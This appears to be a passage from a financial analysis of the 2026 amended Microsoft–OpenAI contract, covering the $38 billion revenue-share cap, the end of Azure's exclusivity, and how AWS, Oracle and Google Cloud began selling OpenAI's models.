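Customers who come to Azure for the models also buy storage, databases and other services. Suppose these purchases add $20 of profit for every $100 of model sales. Microsoft's total profit per $100 of model sales would then have risen from $50 to $70 under the new terms, and losing 29% of sales would cancel that gain, compared with 40% without the other purchases. This is the more serious version of the bear case, because customers who leave also take profitable business unrelated to OpenAI.

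Another omission favours Microsoft. If the revenue share still covers OpenAI's income from other clouds, as the companies said in February, Microsoft gets back up to $20 of every $100 that moves to AWS. The actual amount would be smaller, because OpenAI owes a share only on what it receives and AWS presumably keeps part of the money. These payments also count towards the cap.

Zitron's leaked figures allow a rough estimate of the size of the business. He reported that Microsoft received $454.7 million in revenue share from OpenAI in the first half of 2025. OpenAI's revenue for that period was reportedly $4.3 billion, 20% of which is $860 million. Zitron took the gap as a reason to question the reported revenue. The Decoder's simpler explanation is that the leaked payments were net of what Microsoft sent back to OpenAI.

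If The Decoder is right, Microsoft sent back about $405 million in six months. At a 20% rate, that implies sales of about $2 billion from Azure's OpenAI service and Bing. The same calculation gives $1.2 billion for all of 2024, which is close to The Information's figure of a $1 billion annual rate in the middle of that year and makes The Decoder's explanation more likely.

At the pace of early 2025, ending the payments would save Microsoft about $800 million a year. Barchart puts Microsoft's operating profit at $38.28 billion for the December 2025 quarter, so the saving would be around half a percent of annual operating profit. Azure's sales of the models have presumably grown since early 2025, but even if they had quadrupled, the saving would be only about 2%. This could be one reason the shares barely moved.

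### The $38 billion cap

The cap applies to OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, which are 20% of OpenAI's revenue. Quartz reported that the rate was unchanged in April, citing a CNBC source with knowledge of the deal. The $38 billion figure comes from The Information's article *OpenAI to Save $97 Billion Through 2030 in Latest Microsoft Deal*, which reported that OpenAI could have owed Microsoft as much as $135 billion through 2030 if it had met its long-term revenue goals, and would now owe far less. *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports*, a Reuters summary by Palyekar (2026), attributed the $38 billion figure to one person with knowledge of the arrangement. The figure equals the $135 billion minus the $97 billion saving, but those two numbers come from the same article, so they don't independently confirm it.

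At a 20% share, OpenAI reaches the $38 billion cap after $190 billion of revenue. Suppose, for illustration, that its revenue is $30 billion in 2026, $60 billion in 2027 and $100 billion in 2028. It would pay Microsoft $6 billion, $12 billion and $20 billion, reaching the cap at the end of 2028, and Microsoft would get no revenue share for 2029 and 2030.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would have been largest in 2029 and 2030. At a 20% share, the $135 billion that OpenAI might have owed corresponds to $675 billion of revenue. If $190 billion of that came by the end of 2028, the other $485 billion would come in 2029 and 2030, and OpenAI would save 20% of it, or $97 billion.

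This path may be too fast at the start. Sacra's *OpenAI 20% Revenue Share to Microsoft* cites an OpenAI projection of slightly more than $13 billion in revenue-share payments for 2026 and 2027 combined, compared with $18 billion on this path. (Sacra's account needs some care, because it says the October 2025 contract extended the share to 2032, whereas Nadella and the April statement both gave 2030.) OpenAI was reportedly taking in about $2 billion a month in the spring, or $24 billion a year, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Microsoft's alliance fractures as cloud exclusivity deal ends*.

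The table starts from that $24 billion and assumes that the cap covers all payments from January 2026. Its last row also assumes that OpenAI's goals cover the same five years.

| OpenAI's revenue from 2026 to 2030 | Total revenue | Payments without a cap | Payments with the cap | Cap reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $24 billion, growing 20% a year | $179 billion | $36 billion | $36 billion | Never |
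| $24 billion, growing 50% a year | $317 billion | $63 billion | $38 billion | Late 2029 |
| OpenAI's long-term goals | $675 billion | $135 billion | $38 billion | End of 2028 on the path above |

The cap makes no difference unless OpenAI's revenue grows by more than about 23% a year. OpenAI is growing much faster than that, so Microsoft has probably given up something. But the amount ranges from nothing to $97 billion, and most of that range depends on revenue that OpenAI hopes to earn in 2029 and 2030. OpenAI's payments will still rise and fall with its revenue until they reach the cap, so Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn* is only partly right when it describes the cap as turning an open-ended expense into a fixed one.

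It's unclear from Reuters' summary whether payments from before April 2026 count towards the $38 billion cap. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would have owed about $0.7 billion for 2024, based on reported revenue, and $2.6 billion for 2025, based on the $13 billion it projected. If that $3.3 billion counts, OpenAI would reach the cap after another $173 billion of revenue instead of $190 billion, which is only about two months sooner on the illustrative path.

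Which revenue the 20% applies to matters more. The leaked payments for 2024 were only about 13% of OpenAI's reported revenue that year. If the gap came from Microsoft's return payments, it should have closed in April, when those payments stopped. If some of OpenAI's revenue is exempt, and the 2024 ratio still holds, OpenAI would need about $285 billion of revenue to reach the cap.

The $97 billion saving is also open to question because it assumes that OpenAI would otherwise have paid the full 20% until the end of 2030. In 2025, OpenAI told some shareholders that it projected the share going to commercial partners, mainly Microsoft, would fall from just under 20% to about 8% by the end of the decade, according to The Information's *OpenAI to Gain $50 Billion From Cutting Revenue Share with Microsoft, Partners*. The October 2025 contract left the percentage unchanged, but the cap seems to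 have since given OpenAI much the same reduction in another form. An investor who had believed OpenAI's projection would already have written off part of the $97 billion.

In return, Microsoft no longer risks losing the payments early if the expert panel declares AGI. On the illustrative path, a declaration at the end of 2027 would have limited Microsoft's total to $18 billion. It can now expect $38 billion, as long as OpenAI earns the revenue assumed.

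Whether the new terms are better for Microsoft depends on how likely early verification of AGI is and how fast OpenAI grows. If OpenAI is certain to meet its goals, Microsoft would receive $18 billion under the old terms if the panel verifies AGI at the end of 2027, and $135 billion if it doesn't do so before 2031. Under the new terms it would receive $38 billion either way. Ignoring the time value of money, the two contracts are worth the same if the chance of early verification is about 83%. Few investors would have put it that high in April. But if OpenAI's revenue grows by only 20% a year, the cap never applies and the protection against AGI costs Microsoft nothing. The new terms are therefore better for Microsoft if OpenAI disappoints or the panel decides early, and worse if OpenAI meets its goals with no verdict on AGI. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so it would recover part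 of that loss through the value of its shares.

Mawson (2026), in *OpenAI's trillion-dollar question*, reported in June that market watchers still counted the fifth of revenue going to Microsoft among OpenAI's structural problems, along with thin margins and continuing losses. That makes sense, because the cap on payments to Microsoft gives OpenAI no relief until it has paid the full $38 billion.

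In August, after Microsoft had disclosed $24.1 billion of annual revenue from OpenAI, Jackson Ader of KeyBanc wanted to know how much of it came from cloud services and how much from the revenue share. Ader told reporters that a larger portion from services would make the business look better, according to Yang (2026) of the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. The split also matters to investors because the cap limits the revenue share but not what OpenAI pays for computing.

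### OpenAI as a rival in software

Microsoft makes much of its money from software, and OpenAI increasingly sells products that do similar work. ChatGPT competes with Copilot for office workers, and OpenAI's Codex with Microsoft's tools for programmers. In March, OpenAI announced that it was building a competitor to GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and sharing code, according to Tom's Hardware.

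The new terms make OpenAI a stronger competitor to Microsoft, though the two were already competing before the agreement was amended. OpenAI can now offer all its products on the clouds where Microsoft's software customers keep their data. Because Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, OpenAI can also license the same models to other makers of office software, who could then build products similar to Copilot.

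The revenue share softens Microsoft's loss when customers switch from Copilot to ChatGPT. If a company moves $100 of spending, Microsoft loses its profit on that $100 but gets $20 from OpenAI at almost no cost. Once OpenAI reaches the cap, Microsoft stops getting the $20. In the faster growth scenarios, this would happen just as OpenAI was becoming a much larger software company.

Berry's argument also applies here. Microsoft's access to good models looks safe, because it can switch Copilot to Anthropic's models or its own if OpenAI falls behind, and can keep using OpenAI's under its licence through 2032 if OpenAI stays ahead. It is less certain that customers will keep paying for Copilot if they can get the same models in a competitor's product, and the brokers did not address this in their quoted comments.

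### Regulators

Reuters also suggested that ending the exclusivity could help Microsoft with UK, US and European competition authorities on the question of whether its ties to OpenAI gave it an unfair advantage in cloud computing and business AI. Wes Miller of Directions on Microsoft told Foley that the change "should help distract regulators" worried about lock-in.

The argument is sound, though limited. A competition authority could have objected that Microsoft was keeping popular models away from rival clouds to draw customers to its own. That complaint is much harder to make when AWS and Google Cloud can sell the same models. The timing also supports the argument, because if Microsoft had sued Amazon and OpenAI, it would have been asking a court to enforce the restriction regulators disliked, and it would probably have had to hand over documents about why it wanted that restriction.

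But "distract" may be the right word, because most of the reasons for an authority to worry about Microsoft's influence over OpenAI remain. Microsoft is still one of OpenAI's largest shareholders and main suppliers, it collects a fifth of OpenAI's revenue while competing with it, and Azure still gets new products first. Authorities can also still investigate what happened while the exclusivity lasted. Its end would not affect complaints about how Microsoft bundles or licenses its other software.

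Neither Reuters nor Miller put a value on the benefit. Doing so would require knowing what regulators would otherwise have done. It is better to treat the benefit as a modest reduction in legal risk than as a reason in itself to give up the exclusivity.

### How far to trust the ratings

Barchart reported on April 29 that the 49 analysts it tracked had a consensus rating of "Strong Buy" on Microsoft. Their average price target was $571.95, 35.1% above the share price. Goldman Sachs rated the shares "Buy" with a $600 target, and Wedbush rated them "outperform" with a $575 target.

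These ratings are very weak evidence about the contract. Almost every analyst recommended Microsoft's shares, and the Strong Buy consensus had lasted through the company's worst quarter since 2008, so analysts would probably have rated the shares highly whether the news was good or bad. The average target was also about 18% above the January peak, before any of the spring's bad news. Wedbush called the agreement a net positive but kept its rating, and MT Newswires reported no change in Wedbush's target. If Wedbush had thought the new terms added much to Microsoft's profits, it would normally have raised the target.

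Sell-side analysts have reasons to be optimistic about the companies they cover. They depend on those companies for access to management, and their employers earn fees when companies issue shares or bonds. US rules limit the problem by barring banks from paying analysts for helping to win particular deals, but analysts still know which companies are their bank's clients.

OpenAI filed confidentially to go public six weeks after the April agreement, and a bank hoping to work on such a large offering had little to gain from publishing a harsh note about OpenAI's contracts. Parekh (2026), a former Goldman Sachs employee who writes the newsletter AI: Reset to Zero, reported that Goldman was the lead bank for all three giant AI companies that had filed to go public by June: SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. Morgan Stanley and twenty other banks joined Goldman on Anthropic's offering, and Parekh expected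 OpenAI's in 2027.

That conflict concerns OpenAI more than Microsoft, whose shares the analysts were rating. It would most likely make them reluctant to say that one company had gained at the other's expense. Wedbush and Barclays each described the agreement as good for both sides, and Wedbush added that it put OpenAI on a strong path towards going public. There is no evidence that either firm was seeking business, and a contract can benefit both parties, particularly when it ends a dispute. Still, the cap moves money from Microsoft to OpenAI dollar for dollar, and the analysts could not have valued it in April because they didn't know its size.

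Directions on Microsoft, which does not compete for work on share offerings, was less enthusiastic. Miller thought that with the agreement both companies were partly admitting that neither was clearly in the lead any more, and Berry said Anthropic was arguably the industry leader now.

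## Amazon's response and what it gained

Amazon began working to sell OpenAI's technology well before Microsoft gave up its exclusivity. On February 27, 2026, Amazon and OpenAI announced a partnership that excluded OpenAI's stateless API, which Microsoft still controlled. The April agreement removed that limit, and the next day AWS began offering OpenAI's models to selected customers.

### The February deal

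OpenAI (2026) and Amazon published the same main terms:

- Amazon would invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion coming first and $35 billion later, subject to conditions.
- OpenAI would buy another $100 billion of AWS services over eight years, on top of an existing $38 billion contract.
- OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts of computing capacity built on Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. A large nuclear power plant produces about 1 gigawatt, according to the technology news site GeekWire.
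- AWS would be the only outside cloud to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running teams of AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks of many steps on a user's behalf.
- The two companies would build a "Stateful Runtime Environment" for agents on Bedrock.

Spread evenly, the extra purchases come to $12.5 billion a year, so in four years OpenAI would pay AWS as much as Amazon had invested. *AWS to Resell OpenAI Products After Microsoft Loses Exclusive License* (Curry, 2026) calls the investment circular for this reason and puts the payback at five years, but acknowledges that OpenAI might have spent the money with Amazon anyway. Both figures understate how long Amazon would take to recover its investment, because they count revenue without subtracting what Amazon must spend on chips, buildings and electricity to earn it.

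The runtime was awkward for Microsoft because it would keep an agent's earlier work, identity and access to tools between requests, so Amazon and OpenAI could treat it as a different product from the stateless API. But the agent would still have to call a model at every step, and each call may look much like an ordinary stateless one. Microsoft still claimed all stateless calls for Azure. A strict reading of that claim could have left a new Amazon product dependent on its main competitor's data centres. The contracts are secret, so it is unclear how they distinguished the runtime from the stateless API, but the runtime is probably the sort of technical workaround that Reuters said OpenAI no longer needed after April.

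Frontier had a similar problem. AWS was to distribute it, but GeekWire reported that it would still run on Azure. The joint announcement said the Trainium chips would help meet demand for Frontier, so OpenAI may have planned to move some of its computing to AWS later.

Amazon's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which GeekWire examined, tie the later $35 billion of its investment in OpenAI to a separate collaboration agreement. If that agreement ends, so does Amazon's obligation to invest the rest. OpenAI could therefore have lost $35 billion of funding, as well as a distributor, if a lawsuit had forced the companies to abandon the collaboration. This gave OpenAI a strong reason to settle with Microsoft.

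### The launch on Bedrock

On April 27, a few hours after Microsoft and OpenAI published their new terms, Jassy wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI's models would be available directly to AWS developers "in the coming weeks". According to Soni and colleagues, Jassy presented this as giving developers more choice, and promised details at an event in San Francisco the next day. (Amazon's shares fell on the day of the post.)

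AWS chief executive Matt Garman appeared at the event with Denise Dresser, OpenAI's chief revenue officer. Altman sent a recorded video because he was in court across the bay for the trial in Musk's lawsuit, Newsday (2026) reported.

AWS launched three products that day, all in limited preview, so customers had to apply for early access. The first was access to OpenAI's models through Bedrock. The second let customers run Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on models that Bedrock served. The third, Bedrock Managed Agents, combines OpenAI's models with the software that runs Codex and with AWS's own tools for operating agents. It gives each agent an AWS identity with defined permissions and logs what the agent does.

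Accounts differ on which models customers could use that day. OpenAI (2026) said it was launching GPT-5.5, then its best model, on Bedrock. According to The Decoder, Garman said GPT-5.4 was available and GPT-5.5 would follow within weeks. Garman's account is more specific and probably more accurate. Both models became generally available on June 1, so any AWS customer in a supported region could use them for live applications.

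| Product | Limited preview | General availability | Status on December 1, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on Bedrock | April 28 (GPT-5.5 possibly later) | June 1 | Available |
| Codex on Bedrock | April 28 | June 1 | Available |
| Bedrock Managed Agents | April 28 | None yet | Public preview |
| GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock | – | September 8 | Available |
| ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace | – | November 9 | Available |
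| GPT-6 Cyber on Bedrock | – | – | Open to eligible customers |

The June dates come from AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026), and the September date comes from Amazon's notice on GPT-6 Astra.

Managed Agents appears to be the runtime the companies promised in February, under a new name. It is also the clearest example of what the April agreement changed. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers OpenAI models, Codex, and Managed Agents (Limited Preview)* (2026) said that all of the agents' inference would run on Bedrock. Before the agreement, that would have been hard to reconcile with Microsoft's claim to every stateless call.

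Yet Managed Agents has been the slowest of the three to arrive. It was still in limited preview in early June, and OpenAI (2026) described it as a public preview on December 1, seven months after the launch. Many companies won't run important work on a preview, so the product AWS and OpenAI built together has probably earned little so far.

In June, the first version of Codex on Bedrock also lacked web search, image generation, a faster mode, and agents that run in the cloud rather than on the programmer's own computer, among other features (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex on Amazon Bedrock Goes GA*). A team that relied on any of these still had a reason to buy Codex from OpenAI.

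From November 9, customers could also buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, through AWS Marketplace. This is a shop for other companies' software and is separate from Bedrock. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace* promised these customers the same features as direct subscribers, at the same time.

At re:Invent, AWS's annual conference, OpenAI added models for finding security flaws in software. JPMorgan Chase is using them to test its own defences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI is also paying for up to $25 million of AWS credits to encourage companies in essential services to try the models, enough for 500 customers at $50,000 each.

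### Buying with money already promised

Customers can get the same OpenAI model from OpenAI, Azure or AWS, and AWS charges the same rates as OpenAI. Committed spend may still make one provider much cheaper than another for a particular customer.

Suppose a company has promised to spend at least $20 million with AWS this year but is on course to use only $16 million of services. Its contract requires it to pay the $4 million difference and doesn't let it carry the unused amount forward. The company also wants $4 million worth of OpenAI's models.

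| Choice | Paid to AWS | Paid to Microsoft | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy no OpenAI models | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Buy them on Bedrock | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Buy them on Azure | $20 million | $4 million | $24 million |

Buying the models on Bedrock adds nothing to the company's bill, because the $4 million counts towards the minimum. If the company bought them on Azure, it would pay Microsoft for the models and also pay AWS for services it never uses, so Azure would have to give the models away to match Bedrock.

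The saving equals the shortfall or the purchase, whichever is smaller. A company only $1 million short of its minimum would save $1 million, because the same models would add $3 million to its total spending on Bedrock and $4 million on Azure. A company that has already met its minimum saves nothing. Contracts that let customers carry unused commitments into the next year would also reduce the advantage.

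AWS doesn't immediately profit from this. In the example, it collects $20 million whether or not the company uses OpenAI's models. If the company does use them, AWS earns less that year than if the company had paid for the shortfall, because AWS has to run the models and presumably pass some of the money to OpenAI. AWS benefits later, if a customer that has used up its commitment signs a larger one or moves more of its data and software to AWS.

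Committed spend also protects Microsoft, because a company that is short of its Azure minimum has just as much reason to buy OpenAI's models there. Such commitments tend to keep customers where they are, so the April agreement probably did more to stop AWS customers from going to Azure for OpenAI's models than to draw Azure's existing customers to AWS. Azure could afford to lose 40% of its sales of the models if serving them costs half of what they sell for. A loss that large now looks less likely, at least among customers with large Azure contracts.

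AWS's decision to match OpenAI's prices is also mildly good news for Microsoft, because AWS did not start a price war, at least in its published prices. Large customers often negotiate private prices, which could be lower.

OpenAI has emphasized customers' committed cloud spending. Colleen Kapase, who runs its partnerships, said in *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy To Drive ‘Scale’* (Haranas, 2026) that cloud providers already have loyal customers with large committed budgets. Haranas also reported that the arrangement benefits AWS's own salespeople, so OpenAI gains a second sales force.

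Buying through an existing cloud can also spare a large company months of checking a new supplier's security and agreeing on a contract. On Bedrock, it can use the access controls, encryption and activity logs it has already approved. GeekWire quoted Dresser as saying that business customers want powerful models in a trusted environment they already know. That is a sales pitch, but a plausible one for banks and drug companies. When the models became generally available, OpenAI published comments from the biotechnology company Amgen, which called AWS an important new path to explore, and from the design software company Autodesk, whose teams were "evaluating" the models. Neither company said how much it planned to spend.

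### What analysts thought AWS had gained

Gil Luria of D.A. Davidson told Soni and colleagues that the change was "essential for OpenAI to be successful in the enterprise market" because the exclusivity had limited how far customers of AWS and Google Cloud could integrate OpenAI's products.

"Essential" may be too strong, since businesses were already buying more model access directly from OpenAI than from Microsoft, but Luria was probably right about companies that do most of their computing on AWS. OpenAI was at a disadvantage there to Anthropic, the company Luria compared it with. Anthropic said that more than 100,000 customers had used its Claude models through Bedrock, according to Curry. Those customers could count Claude towards their AWS commitments, but they couldn't do the same with GPT-5.4 until the end of April.

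Luria's argument is mainly about OpenAI's gain, while AWS's gain was partly defensive. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Sell OpenAI Tech After Microsoft Cedes Exclusivity* (2026), cloud customers who wanted OpenAI's newest models had been taking their business to Microsoft for three years. Garman told Bloomberg that customers had been asking for the models "for a really long time". Curry called the deal a major boon for AWS, whose lead in cloud computing had shrunk as customers shifted work to Azure. None of them said how many customers had left because of OpenAI, and AWS's lead could have shrunk for other reasons too.

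Larbi Belkhit of ABI Research was already positive about the February partnership, and *AWS Secures a Strategic Advantage Through Its Latest OpenAI Partnership Extension* (Belkhit, 2026) highlighted AWS's exclusive right to distribute Frontier. But six weeks later, Info-Tech Research Group (2026), which advises companies on technology purchases, declared exclusivity "officially dead" as a way of keeping competitors out, now that OpenAI's models were on both Bedrock and Foundry. It told customers to make sure their contracts let them switch models and clouds.

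Info-Tech's view has proved more accurate for the models. AWS was Azure's only large rival selling them for about four months after general availability, until Google Cloud reached its own agreement with OpenAI in October. AWS may gain more from its exclusive right to Frontier, but there is little evidence of that yet. Haranas's November summary of what OpenAI sells through each cloud marketplace lists its models, Codex and several versions of ChatGPT, but not Frontier.

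### How much of the business was new

AWS gains revenue when a customer moves spending from Azure or from OpenAI's own API, or starts using AI for something it wouldn't otherwise have done. If a customer switches $100 of Bedrock spending from Claude to GPT-5.5, AWS's sales don't change. So many customers already used Claude on Bedrock that some of OpenAI's sales there must have replaced Anthropic's.

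Jassy would dispute how much OpenAI's models replace others on Bedrock. On Amazon's October earnings call, he predicted that most customers would use several models, often within one application (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). He also argued that companies that run models near their data then buy more storage, networking and ordinary computing. Both claims are reasonable, though Jassy has a commercial interest in them. If they're right, adding OpenAI increases total use of Bedrock by more than a simple comparison of two models would suggest.

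Azure also kept its right to receive OpenAI's products first, except for features it doesn't support. Newsday noted that Altman seemed to suggest in his April 28 video that Amazon had the necessary capabilities when he praised AWS as infrastructure that customers already trust for their most important work. But the exception depends on what Azure can support, so Amazon's strengths alone wouldn't trigger it. Even without a formal head start, Azure had another five weeks before AWS opened the models to all its customers.

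Switching clouds is slow. Noah Kenney of the consultancy Digital 520 said that companies that had spent years building on Azure "will not migrate overnight, nor should they", in comments republished by longform.social. He pointed to the time needed to connect data, check compliance and get purchases approved. There are no early sales figures, but this suggests that they would understate AWS's eventual gain.

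By the end of October, neither Amazon nor OpenAI seems to have said how much business the new products had brought in. Jassy told investors that Bedrock was processing nearly 17 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) as a year earlier, and that Fortune 500 companies were spending nearly seven times as much on it. OpenAI's main models were added during that year, but both figures cover every model on Bedrock, including Anthropic's, which were already there. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the growth would have happened without OpenAI.

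OpenAI came closer to giving a figure on December 1, when it said its models had grown faster on Bedrock than any other provider's "in less than 6 months". This is encouraging for OpenAI but is weak evidence of how large the business is. A newcomer whose monthly sales rose from $1 million to $20 million would have grown twentyfold but added only $19 million, while an established provider that doubled its sales from $200 million to $400 million would have added $200 million.

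The leaked revenue-share figures suggest that Azure and Bing were selling OpenAI's models at a rate of about $4 billion a year in early 2025. If Bedrock reached the same level, and all of it was new business, it would add about 2% to AWS's annualised revenue, which Amazon (2026) put at $184 billion in the third quarter. That would account for about 3 percentage points of AWS's 39.3% growth. Demand for AI has risen a lot since early 2025, so Bedrock's sales of OpenAI's models could eventually be much larger, but some would replace sales of Claude.

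OpenAI's own purchases should bring AWS more than that. The additional commitment alone averages $12.5 billion a year, about three times the hypothetical $4 billion, although the companies haven't published a payment schedule and the early years may well be smaller. Most of the revenue Amazon can expect from OpenAI therefore comes from renting it computing power. Amazon secured the additional commitment in February, two months before Microsoft gave up its sales exclusivity. The April agreement may have made that revenue safer by removing the threat of a lawsuit and giving OpenAI another way to earn the money it owes.

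### Amazon's stake in OpenAI

Amazon has invested the full $50 billion and owns roughly 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cited a Financial Times report of July 31. That appears to have been the latest public figure as of early December.

The percentage is slightly lower than 5.9%, which is $50 billion as a share of the $852 billion Curry gave as OpenAI's value after the funding round. OpenAI may have issued more shares by July, or the Financial Times may have counted employees' share options. Either would lower Amazon's percentage.

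It isn't clear why Amazon paid the remaining $35 billion when it did. According to GeekWire, Amazon could buy the shares at any time until the end of 2028, but two events could force it to buy them sooner. One was a stock market listing, for which Amazon's deadline was four weeks after OpenAI notified it of a confidential filing or five business days after OpenAI filed publicly, whichever was later. OpenAI had apparently filed only confidentially by July, so that deadline had probably not arrived.

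The other event was a milestone that the companies blacked out in the filings. Curry guessed in April that the end of Microsoft's exclusivity was one of the conditions for the $35 billion. The timing fits that guess, but it would fit equally well if Amazon had just decided to buy. Some journalists had speculated that the milestone was AGI. Altman seemed to rule that out in February, when he told CNBC that OpenAI was no longer signing deals that would end when it reached AGI.

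Amazon had good reason to buy the later shares if it thought OpenAI's value was rising, because it would benefit from any increase after February. The February agreement fixed the price of those shares, even if OpenAI listed before Amazon bought them, according to the copy of Amazon's filing published by Boardroom Alpha.

Microsoft, however, gains more than Amazon when OpenAI's value rises, because it owns about 25% of OpenAI, five times Amazon's stake. If sales through AWS add $10 billion to OpenAI's value, Microsoft's stake would gain about $2.5 billion and Amazon's about $500 million. Microsoft may also collect a fifth of what OpenAI earns on Bedrock until the payments reach the cap, while Amazon keeps whatever AWS makes from running the models.

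## Google Cloud's response and its October agreement with OpenAI

Google Cloud, like AWS, became free to sell OpenAI's models on April 27, 2026, but didn't announce a deal until October 21. When it did, only selected customers could try the models. Google had less to gain than Amazon and more to lose, because it makes one of the leading model families itself.

### Google's dealings with Anthropic and OpenAI

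Google has long sold other companies' models alongside its own. In 2023 it added Meta's Llama 2 and Anthropic's Claude 2 to Model Garden, The Decoder reported. At the time, OpenAI's GPT models were exclusive to Microsoft, and PaLM, the forerunner of Gemini, was exclusive to Google.

Google has since become a large investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. It also sells Claude, and cloud providers usually take a share of such sales. Anthropic said in a filing that 47% of its 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to the Reuters report *OpenAI to sell its top models on Google Cloud* (Hu, 2026). On April 7, three weeks before Microsoft's exclusivity ended, Google gave some customers early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Gerstenhaber (2026), in *Claude Mythos Preview*, called Anthropic's most powerful model.

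Like Google, Amazon sells Claude and owns part of Anthropic, so the main difference between them was Google's Gemini. Amazon's investment in OpenAI also gave it a direct interest in OpenAI's sales, while Google had made no comparable investment.

In July 2025, OpenAI was struggling to find enough computing capacity for ChatGPT and added Google Cloud to its official list of suppliers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI taps Google Cloud to access much-needed GPUs for ChatGPT* (2025). OpenAI said it was using Google Cloud to run ChatGPT and its API, according to ifeng's *OpenAI Models Will Land on Google Cloud* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. Google could therefore run OpenAI's models for OpenAI, but couldn't sell access to them to its own customers.

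Google could sell OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Google Cloud's documentation lists two, gpt-oss 120B and gpt-oss 20B, and describes the larger one's results on reasoning tests as close to those of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller proprietary models. Neither could replace OpenAI's best models, which stayed on Azure.

### Why the listing took six months

Analysts' comments in April gave little reason to expect a long wait. David Berry of Directions on Microsoft told Foley that companies were generally adopting several models and suppliers to avoid depending on one. Luria expected OpenAI to make gains on both Google Cloud and AWS. Google Cloud's chief executive, Thomas Kurian, had told Reuters in an earlier interview that its platform was open and that the company welcomed any model popular with developers. Hu does not date that interview, but OpenAI's models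 would have met that description at any time since 2023.

One documented reason AWS was first is the head start it had from its February partnership with OpenAI. Neither Hu nor Axios's report on the agreement explains why Google needed until October.

Oracle was also quicker than Google. On June 11, DataCenterNews' *OpenAI & Oracle to offer models on OCI Marketplace* (2026) reported that Oracle's customers would soon be able to spend their cloud credits on OpenAI's models and Codex. So OpenAI was willing to add another cloud within weeks. But according to Haranas, Oracle's customers buy access to OpenAI's own API through Oracle's marketplace. That is probably much simpler to set up than running the models inside another company's cloud, the arrangement Google eventually agreed to.

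Google may also have wanted a stronger model of its own on sale before it offered OpenAI's. It made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on October 13, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and announced the OpenAI agreement eight days later. This order makes commercial sense because customers comparing the two companies' models would see Google's newest. The timing could be a coincidence, since OpenAI was releasing its GPT-6 models at about the same time. Google also had no great need to hurry, because its cloud business was already growing faster than Amazon's or Microsoft's.

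### The October 21 agreement

The agreement covers three models. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) summarises Google's descriptions: GPT-6 Astra is for demanding coding, research and professional work; GPT-6.1 Sol comes close to Astra at a lower cost; and GPT-6 Luna is a fast, cheap model for everyday tasks. AWS had been selling Astra for six weeks by then.

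Customers reach the models through Google Cloud's APIs. Programmers can also connect the Codex desktop app or command-line version to Google's platform. Codex still runs on the programmer's computer, but Google Cloud processes its requests to the model. OpenAI and Google also plan to add the models to Antigravity, Google's programming environment, and to Gemini Agent.

Customers buy the models through Google Cloud Marketplace. The cost appears on their normal Google Cloud bill and counts towards their committed spend, as it does at AWS. Purchases also count towards Flexible Savings Plans. According to *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI* (Pogorelec, 2026), these plans offer lower prices across different companies' models in return for a monthly spending commitment. A company that commits to spending $50,000 a month through Google Cloud could spend it all on Gemini one month and on GPT-6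 the next without losing the discount.

Google had not published prices for OpenAI's models by October 22, so customers couldn't tell whether it would match OpenAI's rates as AWS does. Google promised to keep customers' data within boundaries they set and not to train models on it. Two features that matter to banks and hospitals were still "coming soon": an option to store no data after answering a request, and Confidential Compute, which protects data during processing.

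The preview was also open by invitation only, and participants could use the models for development and internal testing but not in live products, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Frontier Models Join Google Cloud’s Model Garden in Limited Preview* (2026). With those limits, the preview can't have produced much revenue.

OpenAI planned general availability "in the coming weeks", but on November 20 Haranas quoted its partnerships chief, Colleen Kapase, as saying that OpenAI was just starting at Google, with "a few pilots with a few customers". She also spoke of pent-up demand. Google's release notes list no general release of a GPT-6 model through November 23. The notes are incomplete, since they also omit the preview, but they list general availability for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and xAI's Grok 4.7 during those weeks, so they would very likely have listed it for OpenAI's models too.

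One sentence in Haranas's article seems to conflict with this, because it lists OpenAI models that Google's customers can already use through an API or deploy themselves. These are probably the gpt-oss models, since customers can't deploy a model themselves unless OpenAI has released its weights.

The models were therefore almost certainly still in preview in late November, and a general release before December would have had to come in the month's last week. Google's preview was 33 days old on November 23, which isn't slow compared with the 34 days AWS took to go from limited preview to general availability in the spring.

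### Extra cloud revenue or lost Gemini sales

Google could profit from this agreement even if customers prefer OpenAI's models. Wallstreetcn's *Archrivals Join Hands* (2026), a Chinese commentary, argued that Google earns money from the model when a customer picks Gemini, and still sells computing, data management and security when the customer picks GPT. It added that a marketplace becomes more valuable as competition between models increases, because customers want to switch more often.

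Mike Leone of Moor Insights & Strategy took a similar view in the Axios report *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* (Fried, 2026). Leone said many Google Cloud customers wanted OpenAI's models without having to move their data. Leone saw the deal as a sign of Google's confidence, since Google now has to win those customers for Gemini while also offering them OpenAI's models. Leone did not think the deal would necessarily hurt Gemini, because customers pay Google for its other services whichever model they choose.

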